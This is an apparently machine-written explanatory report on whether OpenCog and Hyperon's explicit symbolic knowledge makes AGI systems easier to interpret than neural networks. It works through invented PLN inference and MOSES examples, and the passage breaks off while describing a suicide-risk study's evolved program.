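# Does explicit symbolic knowledge make OpenCog-style AGI systems easier to interpret than neural networks?

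## The claim, the OpenCog design and what interpretability means

OpenCog is an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and reason across roughly the same range of tasks as people. Its developers released the first code in January 2008 and have since redesigned it under the name Hyperon. An OpenCog system stores much of its knowledge as explicit statements, such as "a cat is an animal", with numbers for how probable each one is and how much evidence supports it. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's large language models, stores its knowledge in learned numbers that have no labels. OpenCog's proponents argue that this difference makes their systems easier to inspect, and therefore safer. Skeptics reply that a few million machine-written statements may be no easier to check than a neural network's numbers.

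### From Webmind to Hyperon

Ben Goertzel started the project and remains its main theorist. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the design back to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run a large population of pattern-recognizing programs across the internet. The computers and networks of the time could not support it, so Goertzel's group turned to a more structured program, the Novamente Cognition Engine, whose source code became the starting point for OpenCog. Goertzel recalls in the paper that the symbolic AI of his youth put him off because "manually encoding all the knowledge required for human-like cognition seemed absurd." So although OpenCog looks like the older rule-based systems, its designers always intended it to learn most of its contents rather than have people type them in.

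OpenCog is both a software framework and a design for a mind that runs on it. The design, called CogPrime, sets out which kinds of memory, reasoning and learning should work together. OpenCog's overview of its code lists systems built with the framework, including robot controllers, a financial system, genomics tools and a virtual dog that plays fetch, but none of them is an AGI. Evidence about how easy a mature OpenCog mind would be to inspect therefore has to come from its components and from small systems.

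Hyperon is a mostly from-scratch rewrite that keeps the earlier theory and adds MeTTa, a programming language for expressing both knowledge and the processes that work on it. In their introduction, Goertzel and colleagues say the redesign aims for "greater scalability, usability and mathematical elegance". They don't list interpretability as an aim there, though Goertzel has since made it a central argument for the system.

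### One fact, stored two ways

The basic unit of knowledge in OpenCog is the *atom*. An atom is either a node, which stands for something such as a concept, or a link, which relates other atoms. "Cat inherits from animal" takes three atoms, two nodes and a link:

```
(InheritanceLink (stv 0.98 0.90)
    (ConceptNode "cat")
    (ConceptNode "animal"))
```

The pair of numbers is the link's *truth value*. The first, 0.98, is its strength, which estimates the probability that a cat is an animal. The second, 0.90, is its confidence, which measures how much evidence supports that estimate. (Both figures are invented for the example.) If the confidence were 0.05 instead, the link would have the same wording but deserve much less trust.

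All of a system's atoms sit in one graph database, the *Atomspace*. A person or a program can query it, for instance for every link that contains the node "cat". Atoms do not change after they are created, but their truth values change as new evidence or new inferences arrive. A current truth value therefore does not show how it was reached, unless some process has kept a record.

Several processes read from the Atomspace and write to it. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the reasoning component. From "cat inherits from animal" and "animal inherits from living thing", it derives "cat inherits from living thing" and calculates a truth value for the new link. Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search (MOSES) evolves small programs that fit data or achieve a goal, keeping the variants that do well. Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) gives atoms importance values, which determine which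 atoms the other processes work on and which ones the system removes from memory. Some such filter is necessary because there are too many possible inferences for any computer to process.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. A language model that correctly completes "a cat is a kind of" does so through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and many of the weights involved also contribute to its sentences about dogs or tax law. The network has no separate entry for cats, or for this fact about them, that someone could find and delete.

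Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every weight, just as anyone who has an Atomspace can print every atom. The difference is how much a reader learns from one printed item. A weight of 0.0137 means nothing alone, while the cat link is close to an English sentence. The argument that OpenCog is more transparent starts from this difference, and much of its strength depends on how many atoms in a working system resemble the cat link.

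### What the proponents claim

Goertzel makes the claim most boldly in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a 2026 essay answering Anthropic and OpenAI on the danger of AI systems that improve themselves. One of the seven conditions on which he says a safe outcome depends is observability, or whether people can tell what a near-AGI is doing, notice when it becomes dangerous and detect it rewriting its own code. He calls a transformer, the network design used in language models, "pretty much a black box" whose goals people can only infer from its behavior. He describes Hyperon's cognition as "more explicit and inspectable". He says that people can read the chains of PLN inference, query the Atomspace and trace how attention moves in ECAN, and that the candidate solutions from MOSES are "literally programs".

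Goertzel applies the contrast to openly published neural networks as well as private ones. He scores an "uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights" low on observability because publishing the weights lets anyone copy and alter a model without letting anyone understand it. He also expects a Hyperon system's growing abilities to be easier to follow, because they would develop through PLN revising beliefs and MOSES proposing and testing programs, and people could watch and reason about each change. He concludes that an interpretable, collectively governed network is the "most auditable, correctable, contestable" basis for AGI available.

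There is a serious argument that explicit symbolic knowledge makes a system easier to interpret. If a system stores its knowledge as statements and reasons by applying known rules to them, an investigator can look up a suspect belief, see what it rests on and correct it at the source. An investigator can't do any of this directly with a neural network's weights.

Similar reasoning appears well outside the OpenCog project. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) defines knowledge as explicit when it is stored in a readable medium separable from the agent that produced it, and counts inspectability among its advantages, "since a person or program can read it". That "or" also admits data that a program can read but that would teach a person nothing, such as a ten-million-row table of serial numbers. The paper grants that implicit knowledge remains indispensable for perception and fluent language.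 Its main open question is how to keep automatically discovered knowledge useful as it accumulates.

An earlier OpenCog paper, Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), makes a more modest claim than the 2026 essay or the position that critics sometimes attribute to the project. It recommends explicit knowledge representation chiefly so that AGIs can inspect one another. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a community of AGIs with similar ethics, in which the others could correct a member that went wrong. That works better if each can easily examine the contents of the others' minds. Their ideal for this purpose is Cyc rather than OpenCog, because Cyc is a hand-built knowledge base in which every copy uses the same standard vocabulary of concepts. They add, however, that most AGI researchers doubt such a fully explicit system could reach advanced AGI with feasible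 computing power.

OpenCog's designers acknowledge that its representation is mixed, with a logical part and a "subsymbolic" part that they compare to attractor neural nets, which store memories as stable patterns of activity. Some of its goals are written statements, while others are only habitual patterns of activity across many atoms. The designers say there is "no guarantee" that the system will pursue even the written goals, because other dynamics may intervene. Each OpenCog system will also learn new concepts from its own experience that "may not possess any compact mapping into shared linguistic symbols". The designers had planned a translation mechanism, Psynese, to let one OpenCog system follow another's thoughts, but nobody had yet implemented it. A human reader would presumably need such a translator at least as much as another OpenCog system would.

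So neither text contains the claim that a person could read through a mature Atomspace and understand it, or that all its atoms would have accurate English names. Goertzel claims only that it is *more* inspectable than a transformer, and this comparison covers only part of Hyperon, which also includes neural networks. Moving from "inspectable" to "most auditable" requires an argument that the essay doesn't contain. Goertzel lists the weakest points of his case as attackers with a lead in one dangerous field, states that rebuild the network's advantages outside it, and the capture of the network's governance. He doesn't include the question of whether inspection still works with a hundred million atoms.

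One objection is that a system that learns for itself will produce most of its atoms without human help, and its concepts need not match English nouns. A typical item might be less like "cat inherits from animal" and more like "concept 51302 becomes slightly more probable when concepts 9118 and 40776 both hold", with a strength of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.2. The system also contains programs evolved for performance rather than clarity, and attention values that shift continually. An auditor would therefore find it about as opaque as a table of weights, despite its symbolic format. In OmegaClaw, a recent agent from Goertzel's team, the symbolic memory is in English, but a language model writes it, and that model is itself a black box.

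In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk that had sponsored some of OpenCog's first developers, published Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. Muehlhauser described what he took to be a common view, that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones, and asked whether this still holds for large systems. He thought a logical system with 200 rules might well be clearer than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he was unsure about 100,000 of each. He noted that one can at least query the Bayesian network directly for the probability of a given proposition, which may not be possible with the logical system.

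An Atomspace has truth values and a query engine, so that complaint does not apply to it, but two of his other remarks do. He described the statements in logic-based systems as typically hand-coded, so their reputation for clarity comes from cases where a person chose every term. In a footnote, he observed that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily clearer than a large neural network. He also asked how much transparency comes from a system itself and how much from the interface people use to examine it. A query engine is such an interface, and it helps most when the investigator already knows roughly what to search for.

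### Four tests

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) showed that machine-learning researchers were using it for several different properties and argued that any claim about interpretability should first define the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by his three notions of transparency.

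*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters to the output in reasonable time. Any kind of model can be too large for this. Lipton concluded that "unwieldy rule lists" and deep decision trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

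*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch in a medical decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models built on anonymous or heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable, even when their arithmetic is simple.

*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Later authors have changed the term's meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, for example, applies it to the procedure by which a finished model produces an output.

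Lipton developed his notions of interpretability with supervised learning in mind, where a model trains on labeled examples and then makes predictions. They need some adapting for an OpenCog system, which keeps rewriting its own memory and acts on the result. The adapted notions give four tests.

*Readability* is decomposability applied to a single item, such as an atom, a program or a piece of a neural network. An item is readable if a person can understand it by looking at it, which is true of the cat link but not of a single weight.

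*Grounding* means that an item's name matches what the item responds to and does in the system. Decomposability presupposes this match, which should not be taken for granted. If someone replaced the name "cat" with "G0417" everywhere in an Atomspace, PLN would derive the same links with the same truth values, because its rules operate on the structure of the graph and on the numbers. Unless a language or vision component ties the name to real words or real cats, the name matters only to the human reader, and the inference rules would not expose a wrong one. Lipton gives a related warning about linear models. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so even a correctly named item may not mean what it appears to mean.

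*Traceability* means that a person can follow a conclusion or action back through the steps and evidence that produced it. The idea comes from Lipton's observation that a decision tree's total size may grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction. A full tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep has 1,048,576 possible endpoints, but each prediction passes through only twenty questions, so a person can easily follow one case even when reading the whole tree is hopeless. The trace must also record the steps the system actually took. Lipton separates transparency from post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the fact and can be plausible but still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

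*Auditability* means that people can check the whole system for a given fault with a feasible amount of work. It is a weaker requirement than simulatability because nobody has to hold everything in mind at once and software can do much of the searching. How feasible an audit is depends heavily on the fault. A query can list every link with high strength and very low confidence, however large the Atomspace, but no query returns "beliefs that would lead the system to harm a patient", because the harm may come from a combination of links that each look harmless on their own. Goertzel explains that PLN does not require a consistent overall view of the world, but builds a consistent model of some part of it when a task needs one. Finding an atom that asserts something is therefore weak evidence that the system will act on it, since a contrary atom elsewhere may prevail.

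This report does not test algorithmic transparency separately, because engineers can study the rules of PLN and the training procedure of a neural network equally well. A proof that either one converges would also not show what it had learned.

An OpenCog system can pass the tests of readability and traceability but fail the test of grounding. Suppose one learns from a veterinary clinic's records and groups patients that receive similar treatment. It names one group "cat" after the most common word in those records, but the group also contains rabbits and ferrets. The system then forms the link "cat inherits from animals that tolerate drug D", with strength 0.93, and applies it to a patient called Tom. Anyone can read the link and trace the conclusion about Tom to two premises and one rule. But Tom is a rabbit, and the drug harms him. The clear trace may even make the error more persuasive.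 Auditability depends on the number of concepts. If one reviewer needed a minute to compare each concept's name with its members, a million concepts would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

A system can also be easy to check even when nobody can interpret its parts. Suppose a small neural network receives ten yes-or-no answers about a patient and outputs "treat" or "refer". Nobody can interpret its weights or say what its internal units stand for. But there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so a program can run the network on all of them in a fraction of a second and list every case in which it recommends a forbidden treatment.

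## One probabilistic inference and what its truth values leave out

Explicit knowledge ought to help most with a single PLN inference, because a person can look up the premises, the rule and the conclusion. The OpenCog project has a demonstration of this kind of reasoning called Amusing Friend, which Ben Goertzel prepared with Eddie Monroe and with Nil Geisweiller, PLN's lead developer. In *AI for Theorem-Proving 2019* (2019), Goertzel called it a "good old example of PLN commonsense reasoning" and wrote that he planned to take a theorem-proving conference through it. The example below also concerns an amusing friend, but its people and numbers are invented, and the numbers are round enough to check by hand.

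### A conclusion about Bob

Imagine an Atomspace that covers 1,000 people, with nodes for habitual joke-tellers, amusing people and welcome guests (people whom others like to invite). A link with strength 0.8 records that 80% of joke-tellers are amusing, and another with strength 0.9 records that 90% of amusing people are welcome guests. Nodes also have truth values, and here a node's strength is the share of the 1,000 people who belong to that group. It is 0.2 for amusing people and 0.3 for welcome guests. We know that Bob is a joke-teller and want to infer whether he is a welcome guest.

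OpenCog's PLN package includes a forward chainer, which starts from known atoms and derives what follows from them, and a backward chainer, which starts from a question. *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper put online in 2013 about a much older rule system, describes how backward chaining usually works. The program searches its database for the fact in question. If the fact isn't there, the program finds a rule whose conclusion matches it and tries to prove that rule's premises in the same way. In Bob's case, the search for "Bob is a welcome guest" leads to "joke-tellers are welcome guests". That link isn't in the Atomspace either, so the search continues to the two links that are stored there.

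PLN's deduction rule joins those two links. Let A stand for joke-tellers, B for amusing people and C for welcome guests. Then s_AB is the strength of the link from A to B, and s_B is the share of all the people who are in B. The rule is:

```
s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)·(s_C − s_B·s_BC) / (1 − s_B)
```

The first product, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, covers the joke-tellers who are amusing. The rest of the formula covers the 20% who are not. To estimate how many of those are welcome guests, it uses the rate among unamusing people in general. Of the 300 welcome guests, 180 are amusing (90% of the 200 amusing people). The other 120 make up 15% of the 800 unamusing people. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.15 adds 0.03, so the new link has a strength of 0.75. A final step applies the link to Bob and gives him a 75% chance of being a welcome guest.

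Someone who doubts this conclusion can question the 80% figure and suppose that only half of joke-tellers are amusing. Putting 0.5 into the formula lowers the result to 0.525, so the reader knows what the correction will do before making it. The reader needs to check the rule only once, because PLN uses the same arithmetic for joke-tellers as for drugs or bridges.

A complete trace also shows what the inference did not use. A reader worried that the system judges guests by nationality can confirm that no atom about nationality appears among the premises. Nationality may still have influenced the observations behind the link strengths, but the reader has only two numbers to investigate. Nobody can get comparable assurance by reading a neural network's weights.

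OpenCog's notation takes some learning. For instance, it has both an InheritanceLink and a SubsetLink. In an OpenCog tutorial, a programmer who goes by luketpeterson admits to getting tripped up by the order of their arguments, and asks "someone smarter than me" why one link type doesn't imply the other. The notation is a real obstacle to readability, but a patient reader with a good manual can get past it.

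### The assumption inside the 0.75

The deduction formula assumes that once you know whether someone is amusing, learning that they tell jokes doesn't change the estimate of how welcome they are. Nothing in the premises supports this independence assumption.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people are joke-tellers, so P(A) = 0.1, and that 80 of them are amusing. There are 200 amusing people, and 20 of those are not welcome guests. All 20 could be joke-tellers, perhaps because constant joking becomes tiring. In that case, 60 of the 80 amusing joke-tellers are welcome. If none of the 20 unamusing joke-tellers is welcome either, only 60 of the 100 joke-tellers are welcome. At the other extreme, all 100 are welcome. Every number used in the inference is the same in both cases, so the premises allow any value from 0.6 to 1.0.

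The width of this range depends on how common joke-tellers are:

| Share of people who are joke-tellers | True values the premises allow | PLN's deduction formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.75 |

The formula has no term for s_A, so its answer never changes. When joke-tellers are rare the premises settle nothing at all, because the few who exist could all be exceptions. Yet the system would store the same kind of atom in every case (the confidence here is again invented):

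```
(InheritanceLink (stv 0.75 0.90)
    (ConceptNode "joke-teller")
    (ConceptNode "welcome guest"))
```

Nothing in this atom shows whether its value was deduced or came from counting joke-tellers at parties, and the next inference will treat 0.75 as an ordinary premise. If 90% of welcome guests and 40% of people overall get wedding invitations, a second deduction gives joke-tellers a 72% chance of getting one. With joke-tellers at 10% of the population, the original and new premises together allow anything from 30% to 100%. That range is nearly twice as wide as the one for the first deduction, though the estimate has only fallen from 75% to 72%.

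Other ways of reasoning with probabilities can show that information is missing by giving a bound instead of a single number. *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, another older paper that went online in 2013, uses the example of Igor, who gets into bar fights. He has more than three drinks on 30% of occasions, and when he does, he fights 60% of the time. From these figures, the paper concludes only that the probability of a fight is at least 0.18. Adding that Igor fights 20% of the time when he drinks less makes the probability exactly 0.32. The paper describes both conclusions as forced by the axioms of probability, which is not true of PLN's 0.75.

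PLN's designers have a reason to prefer a single number. A range such as "0.3 to 1.0" gives little help to a robot that has to act, and ranges often widen with each step until they are useless. Assuming independence is also common. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Representing uncertainty in rule-based systems* presents it as one simple way to combine uncertain conditions, using the example of a dead car battery whose possible causes are an electrical fault and old age. Without evidence that joke-tellers are unusual guests, 0.75 is a sensible guess. But the system stores that guess in the same form as a measurement, which makes it difficult to audit.

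The formula's other hidden inputs are s_B and s_C, the overall frequencies of the groups. PLN uses these *term probabilities* as well as the strengths of the links. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (Goertzel, 2024) contrasts this with the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), another uncertain-reasoning framework aimed at AGI, whose rules use only the frequencies of relationships. As the title indicates, the two systems often give similar results when term probabilities are highly uncertain.

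Someone who reads only the two links can't trace the whole calculation, because it also uses term probabilities. Suppose again that Bob's Atomspace contains 1,000 people, but also 9,000 chairs, songs and cities. If the system measures group sizes against everything in the Atomspace, amusing people make up 2% of the total instead of 20%, and welcome guests 3% instead of 30%. The deduced strength falls from 0.75 to 0.72, though no fact about any person has changed. The choice of population can matter much more when the links are weaker. A usable trace must therefore include the term probabilities and the population they refer to.

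### How much evidence a confidence of 0.9 represents

A truth value's second number, confidence, comes from a simple formula. If n is the number of observations behind a statement, then:

```
c = n / (n + k)
```

Here k is a constant that sets how quickly confidence approaches 1. A confidence of 0.9 means 90 observations if k is 10, and 7,200 if k is 800. NARS uses a similar measure. Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives a confidence approaching 0.5 for a conclusion with one unit of evidence. That corresponds to a k of 1, so a NARS confidence of 0.9 represents only nine observations.

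An atom printed with "0.90" doesn't show k. Two Atomspaces could contain identical links even though one has eighty times as much evidence as the other, and a reader would have to check each system's settings to find out. If someone copied atoms from one system to the other without converting them, the merged system would give the imported evidence far too much or too little weight.

More observations would not settle the doubt about Bob either, because the independence assumption introduces an error separate from sampling error. Even if every premise were measured perfectly, the true share of joke-tellers who are welcome could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0. A reader who treated the derived link as a count of 7,200 joke-tellers, 75% of them welcome, would allow only for sampling error and put that share between about 0.74 and 0.76.

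In PLN's theory, a truth value is more than a pair of numbers. OpenCog describes it as a "second order distribution", which assigns a probability to each possible value of a probability. Such a distribution could cover the whole range from 0.6 to 1.0, but only if the deduction rule widened it to account for the independence assumption. A distribution calculated solely from the number of observations would be as misleadingly narrow as the pair.

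### Counting the same evidence twice

When new evidence arrives about an existing link, PLN uses *revision* to combine it with the old. Basic revision averages the strengths, weighted by the amount of evidence. NARS's logic does the same in a test case from SWI-Prolog's *nal examples*. One source gives "birds are swimmers" a strength of 1 and a confidence of 0.8, and another gives it a strength of 0 and a confidence of 0.5. With k = 1, the first source has four observations, all of swimming birds, and the second has one, of a bird that doesn't swim. Four of the five observations are of swimming birds, so the combined strength is 0.8 and the confidence is 5/6, or 0.83.

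Any other value of k would give the same 0.83. With k = 10, the sources would have 40 and 10 observations, and 50/60 is again 0.83. Revision therefore produces consistent-looking results whatever k is, so nobody could discover a wrong setting by watching links revise one another.

Revision also discards any record of whether the sources it merges disagreed. A link with strength 0.5 might come from 180 people with mixed opinions of joke-tellers, or from 90 people in one town who all found them amusing and 90 in another who all didn't. Someone planning a party would want to know which, but the revised truth value is the same in both cases.

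The most serious problem arises when the evidence isn't separate. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* describes NARS's revision rule as combining "distinct bodies of evidence" for the same statement. Suppose that 90 observations support "joke-tellers are amusing", giving it a confidence of 0.9 with k = 10. If the same observations arrive again under another name, revision counts 180 of them and raises the confidence to 180/190, or about 0.95. The strength remains 0.8, so nothing looks wrong, and the link appears better supported than it is.

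This can happen without anyone importing a file twice. PLN can reverse a link using Bayes' rule. If 80% of joke-tellers are amusing, and joke-tellers and amusing people make up 10% and 20% of the population, then 40% of amusing people must be joke-tellers. Reversing that link gives back the original 80%. If the system treats this result as independent evidence, it will revise the first link using evidence derived from that same link. After ten such loops, each counted as another 90 observations, the confidence reaches 0.99, although no new joke-tellers have been observed.

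A change in confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 may determine which of two claims a system prefers. When NARS chooses between competing answers to a question about how true something is, it prefers the one with the higher confidence. Under a rule like that, again with k = 10, a claim with 90 observations should lose to a rival with 150, whose confidence is 0.94. If the system counts those 90 observations twice, the first claim's confidence rises to 0.95 and it wins instead.

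### What a stored inference history would restore

Defenders of PLN can reasonably reply to much of this that the two numbers are only a summary, and that a system can also store the steps that led to them. If the history of "joke-tellers are welcome guests" includes the deduction rule, a reader knows that the inference relied on an independence assumption. If it includes the premises and their truth values, the reader can calculate the range from 0.6 to 1.0. And if each history leads back to identifiable observations, the software can compare two histories and avoid adding them together when they overlap.

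PLN already has to build much of this structure to reason. In a mailing-list exchange, Nil Geisweiller described OpenCog's rule engine as an "inference tree builder". The Hyperon forum's introduction, *About PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks)*, likewise says that PLN produces derivations as it reasons. Goertzel and colleagues report that Geisweiller has found that pattern mining, the search for regularities in data, can work as a special form of inference in Hyperon. If so, some learned patterns could have the same kind of derivation.

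OpenCog also uses past steps to choose later ones. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) describes a method prototyped in OpenCog. The engine keeps an *inference context*, which contains the steps taken so far, the reason for the inference and any temporary assumptions. It uses this context to estimate whether a possible next step will help it reach its goal. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) describes a related technique, in which an inference uses knowledge saved from similar inferences elsewhere. In 2019 Goertzel and Geisweiller were working on improving the system's reasoning by having it study its past commonsense inferences.

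The records these methods need may not be enough for an auditor. A program can learn which steps tend to succeed from a sample of old inferences, or from summary statistics, and discard the rest. An auditor investigating one bad decision needs the history of that decision, including the truth values at the time, because the premises may have changed or the system may have deleted them. So even though PLN produces a derivation while it runs, an auditor may not be able to find it six months later.

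Disk space probably doesn't prevent this. Suppose each record of a deduction takes 128 bytes, enough for the rule, the time, the result and four inputs with their truth values. Fifty million deductions would need 6.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Human attention is much scarcer. A single prediction from a decision tree follows one path, but every PLN deduction joins two links, and each of those may have come from two more. Ten levels back, a conclusion could depend on 1,024 original links. Few people will read that many, though software can search them for a suspicious premise.

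A reasoning system also has to keep its conclusions up to date. *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning* describes MRS, a rule system that recorded how conclusions depended on their premises so that it could retract and recalculate them. Recalculating after every tiny change would be wasteful, so MRS left a conclusion alone if a premise's truth value changed by less than a set cutoff. This is reasonable, but it means that a conclusion may no longer quite agree with its recorded premises. An auditor who repeats the calculation would have to know the cutoff to tell an acceptable difference from a fault.

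Even a perfect history of an inference contains only the steps the system took. Goertzel and colleagues call inference control, the choice of which steps to take in which context, PLN's biggest challenge. According to *Patterns of Cognition*, forward chaining may choose steps by how interesting or surprising their conclusions are. Suppose the Atomspace also contains a link saying that Bob insulted his last three hosts. If the search never reached that link, the derivation of Bob's 75% will contain no errors but will omit the most important fact about him. A reader can find the omission by querying every link that mentions Bob, which works well for 20 links but not for 20,000.

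We can't learn much about this problem from the simplest tests. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues ran PLN on two standard test problems from another branch of probabilistic logic. Their preliminary results suggested that PLN handled both adequately and that OpenCog's attention system, ECAN, added little. When PLN can solve a problem without much help in choosing its steps, a trace is unlikely to have missed anything.

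### When atoms contradict one another

Looking for contradictions in PLN is less useful to an auditor trying to find errors than it might seem because, as Goertzel has said, PLN needs consistency only in the knowledge it is using for a task.

This tolerance is useful because in classical logic a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. "Bob is amusing" and "Bob is not amusing" together imply that Bob is a teapot. A *paraconsistent* logic blocks such derivations, so a contradiction about Bob doesn't affect unrelated beliefs. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes one such logic as isomorphic to PLN, meaning that the two have the same structure. It argues that logics of this sort can help a system reason even about itself without losing the ability to tell truth from falsehood. Any system that learns from unreliable sources needs something similar, and for an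 auditor it means that one bad atom is less likely to corrupt everything else.

But contradictions can also be hard to see. Suppose the Atomspace records that half of all people are joke-tellers, that 80% of joke-tellers are amusing and that 20% of all people are amusing. Each number is plausible alone, but they can't all be right, since amusing joke-tellers would already make up 40% of the population. A program can easily check groups of three numbers like these, but no known method can quickly check, in all cases, whether all the numbers in the database are consistent together. Just 30 yes-or-no properties give more than a billion kinds of person, and the numbers are consistent only if some mixture of those kinds fits every one of them.

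PLN's shortcuts can create conflicts even when the original premises agree. Suppose that joke-tellers are again 10% of the population, and that the Atomspace also has a node for noisy people, who are 20% of the population. Of the joke-tellers, 70% are noisy, but only 20% of noisy people are welcome guests. The deduction rule can now link joke-tellers to welcome guests through "amusing", which gives 0.75 as before, or through "noisy", which gives 0.24. If both results have a confidence of 0.9 and the system counts them as separate evidence, revision will average them to 0.49 and raise the confidence to 0.95.

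Both routes gave impossible answers, and so did their average. The premises about amusing people require at least 60% of joke-tellers to be welcome guests, and those about noisy people allow at most 70%. All the premises can be true together, but only if the real figure is within that range. The example is deliberately awkward, and a longer inference that considered amusement and noise together could avoid the error. Still, the final atom has the highest confidence of the three results, and nobody could detect the error from that atom alone.

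With the full history, an auditor could detect it by calculating the minimum that the premises about amusing people allow, 0.6, and noticing that 0.49 is below it. Predicting the system's next conclusion is harder. Bob is likely to get an invitation if the system's local model of the party includes only "amusing", but not if it includes only "noisy". The Atomspace contains both links, so to predict the conclusion, the auditor must also know which one inference control will reach first.

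## Programs evolved by MOSES

An evolved program contains its whole rule, with no search process deciding which premises count. Someone who has the program and its inputs can therefore work out the output by hand and get the same answer as the computer. This is why Goertzel's remark that MOSES's candidate solutions are "literally programs" is appealing. But a complete program can still be too long to follow, or short but full of conditions that mean little. MOSES also often uses many programs at once to make a decision.

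Moshe Looks introduced MOSES in his doctoral thesis, *Competent Program Evolution* (2006). OpenCog uses it for more than fitting data. *Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, by Goertzel, Looks and colleagues, gives evolution a central role in the design, as the process that keeps making new concepts and procedures from pieces of old ones. Developers have since begun porting MOSES to Hyperon with *metta moses*, a version written in MeTTa.

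### How MOSES builds a program

Imagine a clinic that wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. It has records of 100 past appointments, with yes-or-no facts about each: whether the patient lived far away, whether it rained, whether the clinic sent a reminder. (The clinic and its numbers are invented.)

MOSES starts from an *exemplar*, a program that already does fairly well. Here the exemplar is the single condition `$distant`, which predicts that everyone who lives far away will miss their appointment. It is correct for 70 of the 100 appointments.

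MOSES then builds a neighborhood of variants around the exemplar by adding adjustable slots, which its developers call *knobs*:

```
and($distant or(KNOB_1 KNOB_2))
```

Suppose the first knob controls a condition about rain and the second a condition about reminders. Each has three settings: leave the condition out, include it, or include its opposite. Two knobs give nine variants, which a computer can try one by one. Twenty knobs give almost 3.5 billion, so MOSES has to search more selectively.

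Looks started from optimization methods that build a statistical model of the good candidates found so far and use it to choose the next ones. These methods work well when a problem splits into parts that can be solved more or less separately, but programs rarely split that way. A person can sometimes get around this by designing a special representation for each problem. Looks wanted MOSES to do this automatically, using the knobs. The version used in the medical study below searches the knob settings by hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements, and by crossover, which mixes the settings of good variants.

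In the clinic's case, the search might find this program:

```
and($distant or($rain !$reminder))
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the program predicts a missed appointment if the patient lives far away and either it is raining or the clinic sent no reminder. Suppose the program is right about 82 of the appointments. It can become the exemplar for another round, usually with a larger set of possible changes.

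Left alone, this process produces clumsy code. According to *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017), which applied MOSES to geographical data, every evolutionary algorithm tends to make its programs bloated and convoluted. A search could easily arrive at the clinic's rule in this form:

```
or(and($distant $rain)
   and($distant $rain !$monday)
   and($distant !$reminder))
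```

The middle line is redundant because the first line already covers every case in which the middle line is true. MOSES applies rewriting rules that delete redundant parts and put the rest into a standard layout, or *normal form*. These rules would turn the seven conditions here back into the three above.

OpenCog's MOSES can also subtract a penalty for complexity from a program's score. Suppose a program gains one point for each correct prediction and loses two for each condition. The rule with three conditions then scores 82 − 6 = 76, and `$distant` scores 70 − 2 = 68. Adding a condition about Mondays that corrects one more prediction would give 83 − 8 = 75, so MOSES would rank the program without it higher.

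Both steps make programs shorter, and shorter programs are usually easier to read. But Looks presented his design as a way to make the search effective and reliable. Normal form reduces the time the search spends on equivalent versions of the same rule, and the length penalty makes programs less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Neither step measures whether a person can understand the result. If a condition about the fourth letter of a patient's surname improved the score as much as one about rain, nothing in MOSES would favor the condition about rain.

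### Reading a program about suicide risk

The Durkheim Project used MOSES to look for signs of suicide risk in the medical notes of US veterans. Poulin, Shiner and colleagues, including Goertzel, published the results in *Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes* (2014). Linas Vepstas, an OpenCog developer and co-author of that paper, described the programs much more fully in *Durkheim Project Data Analysis Report* (2013).

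The researchers began with a random sample of 100 veterans who had died by suicide in 2009. Thirty had not used the veterans' health service in their last year, which left about 70 with notes to analyze. The team matched them with two groups of patients who had not died by suicide, one of 70 who had not used mental health services and one of 70 who had spent time in a psychiatric ward. They spent most of the analysis trying to distinguish the suicide group from the psychiatric group, because clinicians consider the two very hard to tell apart.

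The notes contained nearly a million words, about 25,000 of them distinct. The software reduced each patient's notes to word counts, ignoring grammar and word order, and turned each count into a yes-or-no input such as "contains 'overdose'". It then kept the roughly 3,000 inputs that best distinguished the groups and gave them to MOSES.

Vepstas prints one of the resulting programs. It has 25 conditions on 23 different words, so it fits easily on a page. Translated into English, it assigns a patient to the suicide group in any of three situations:

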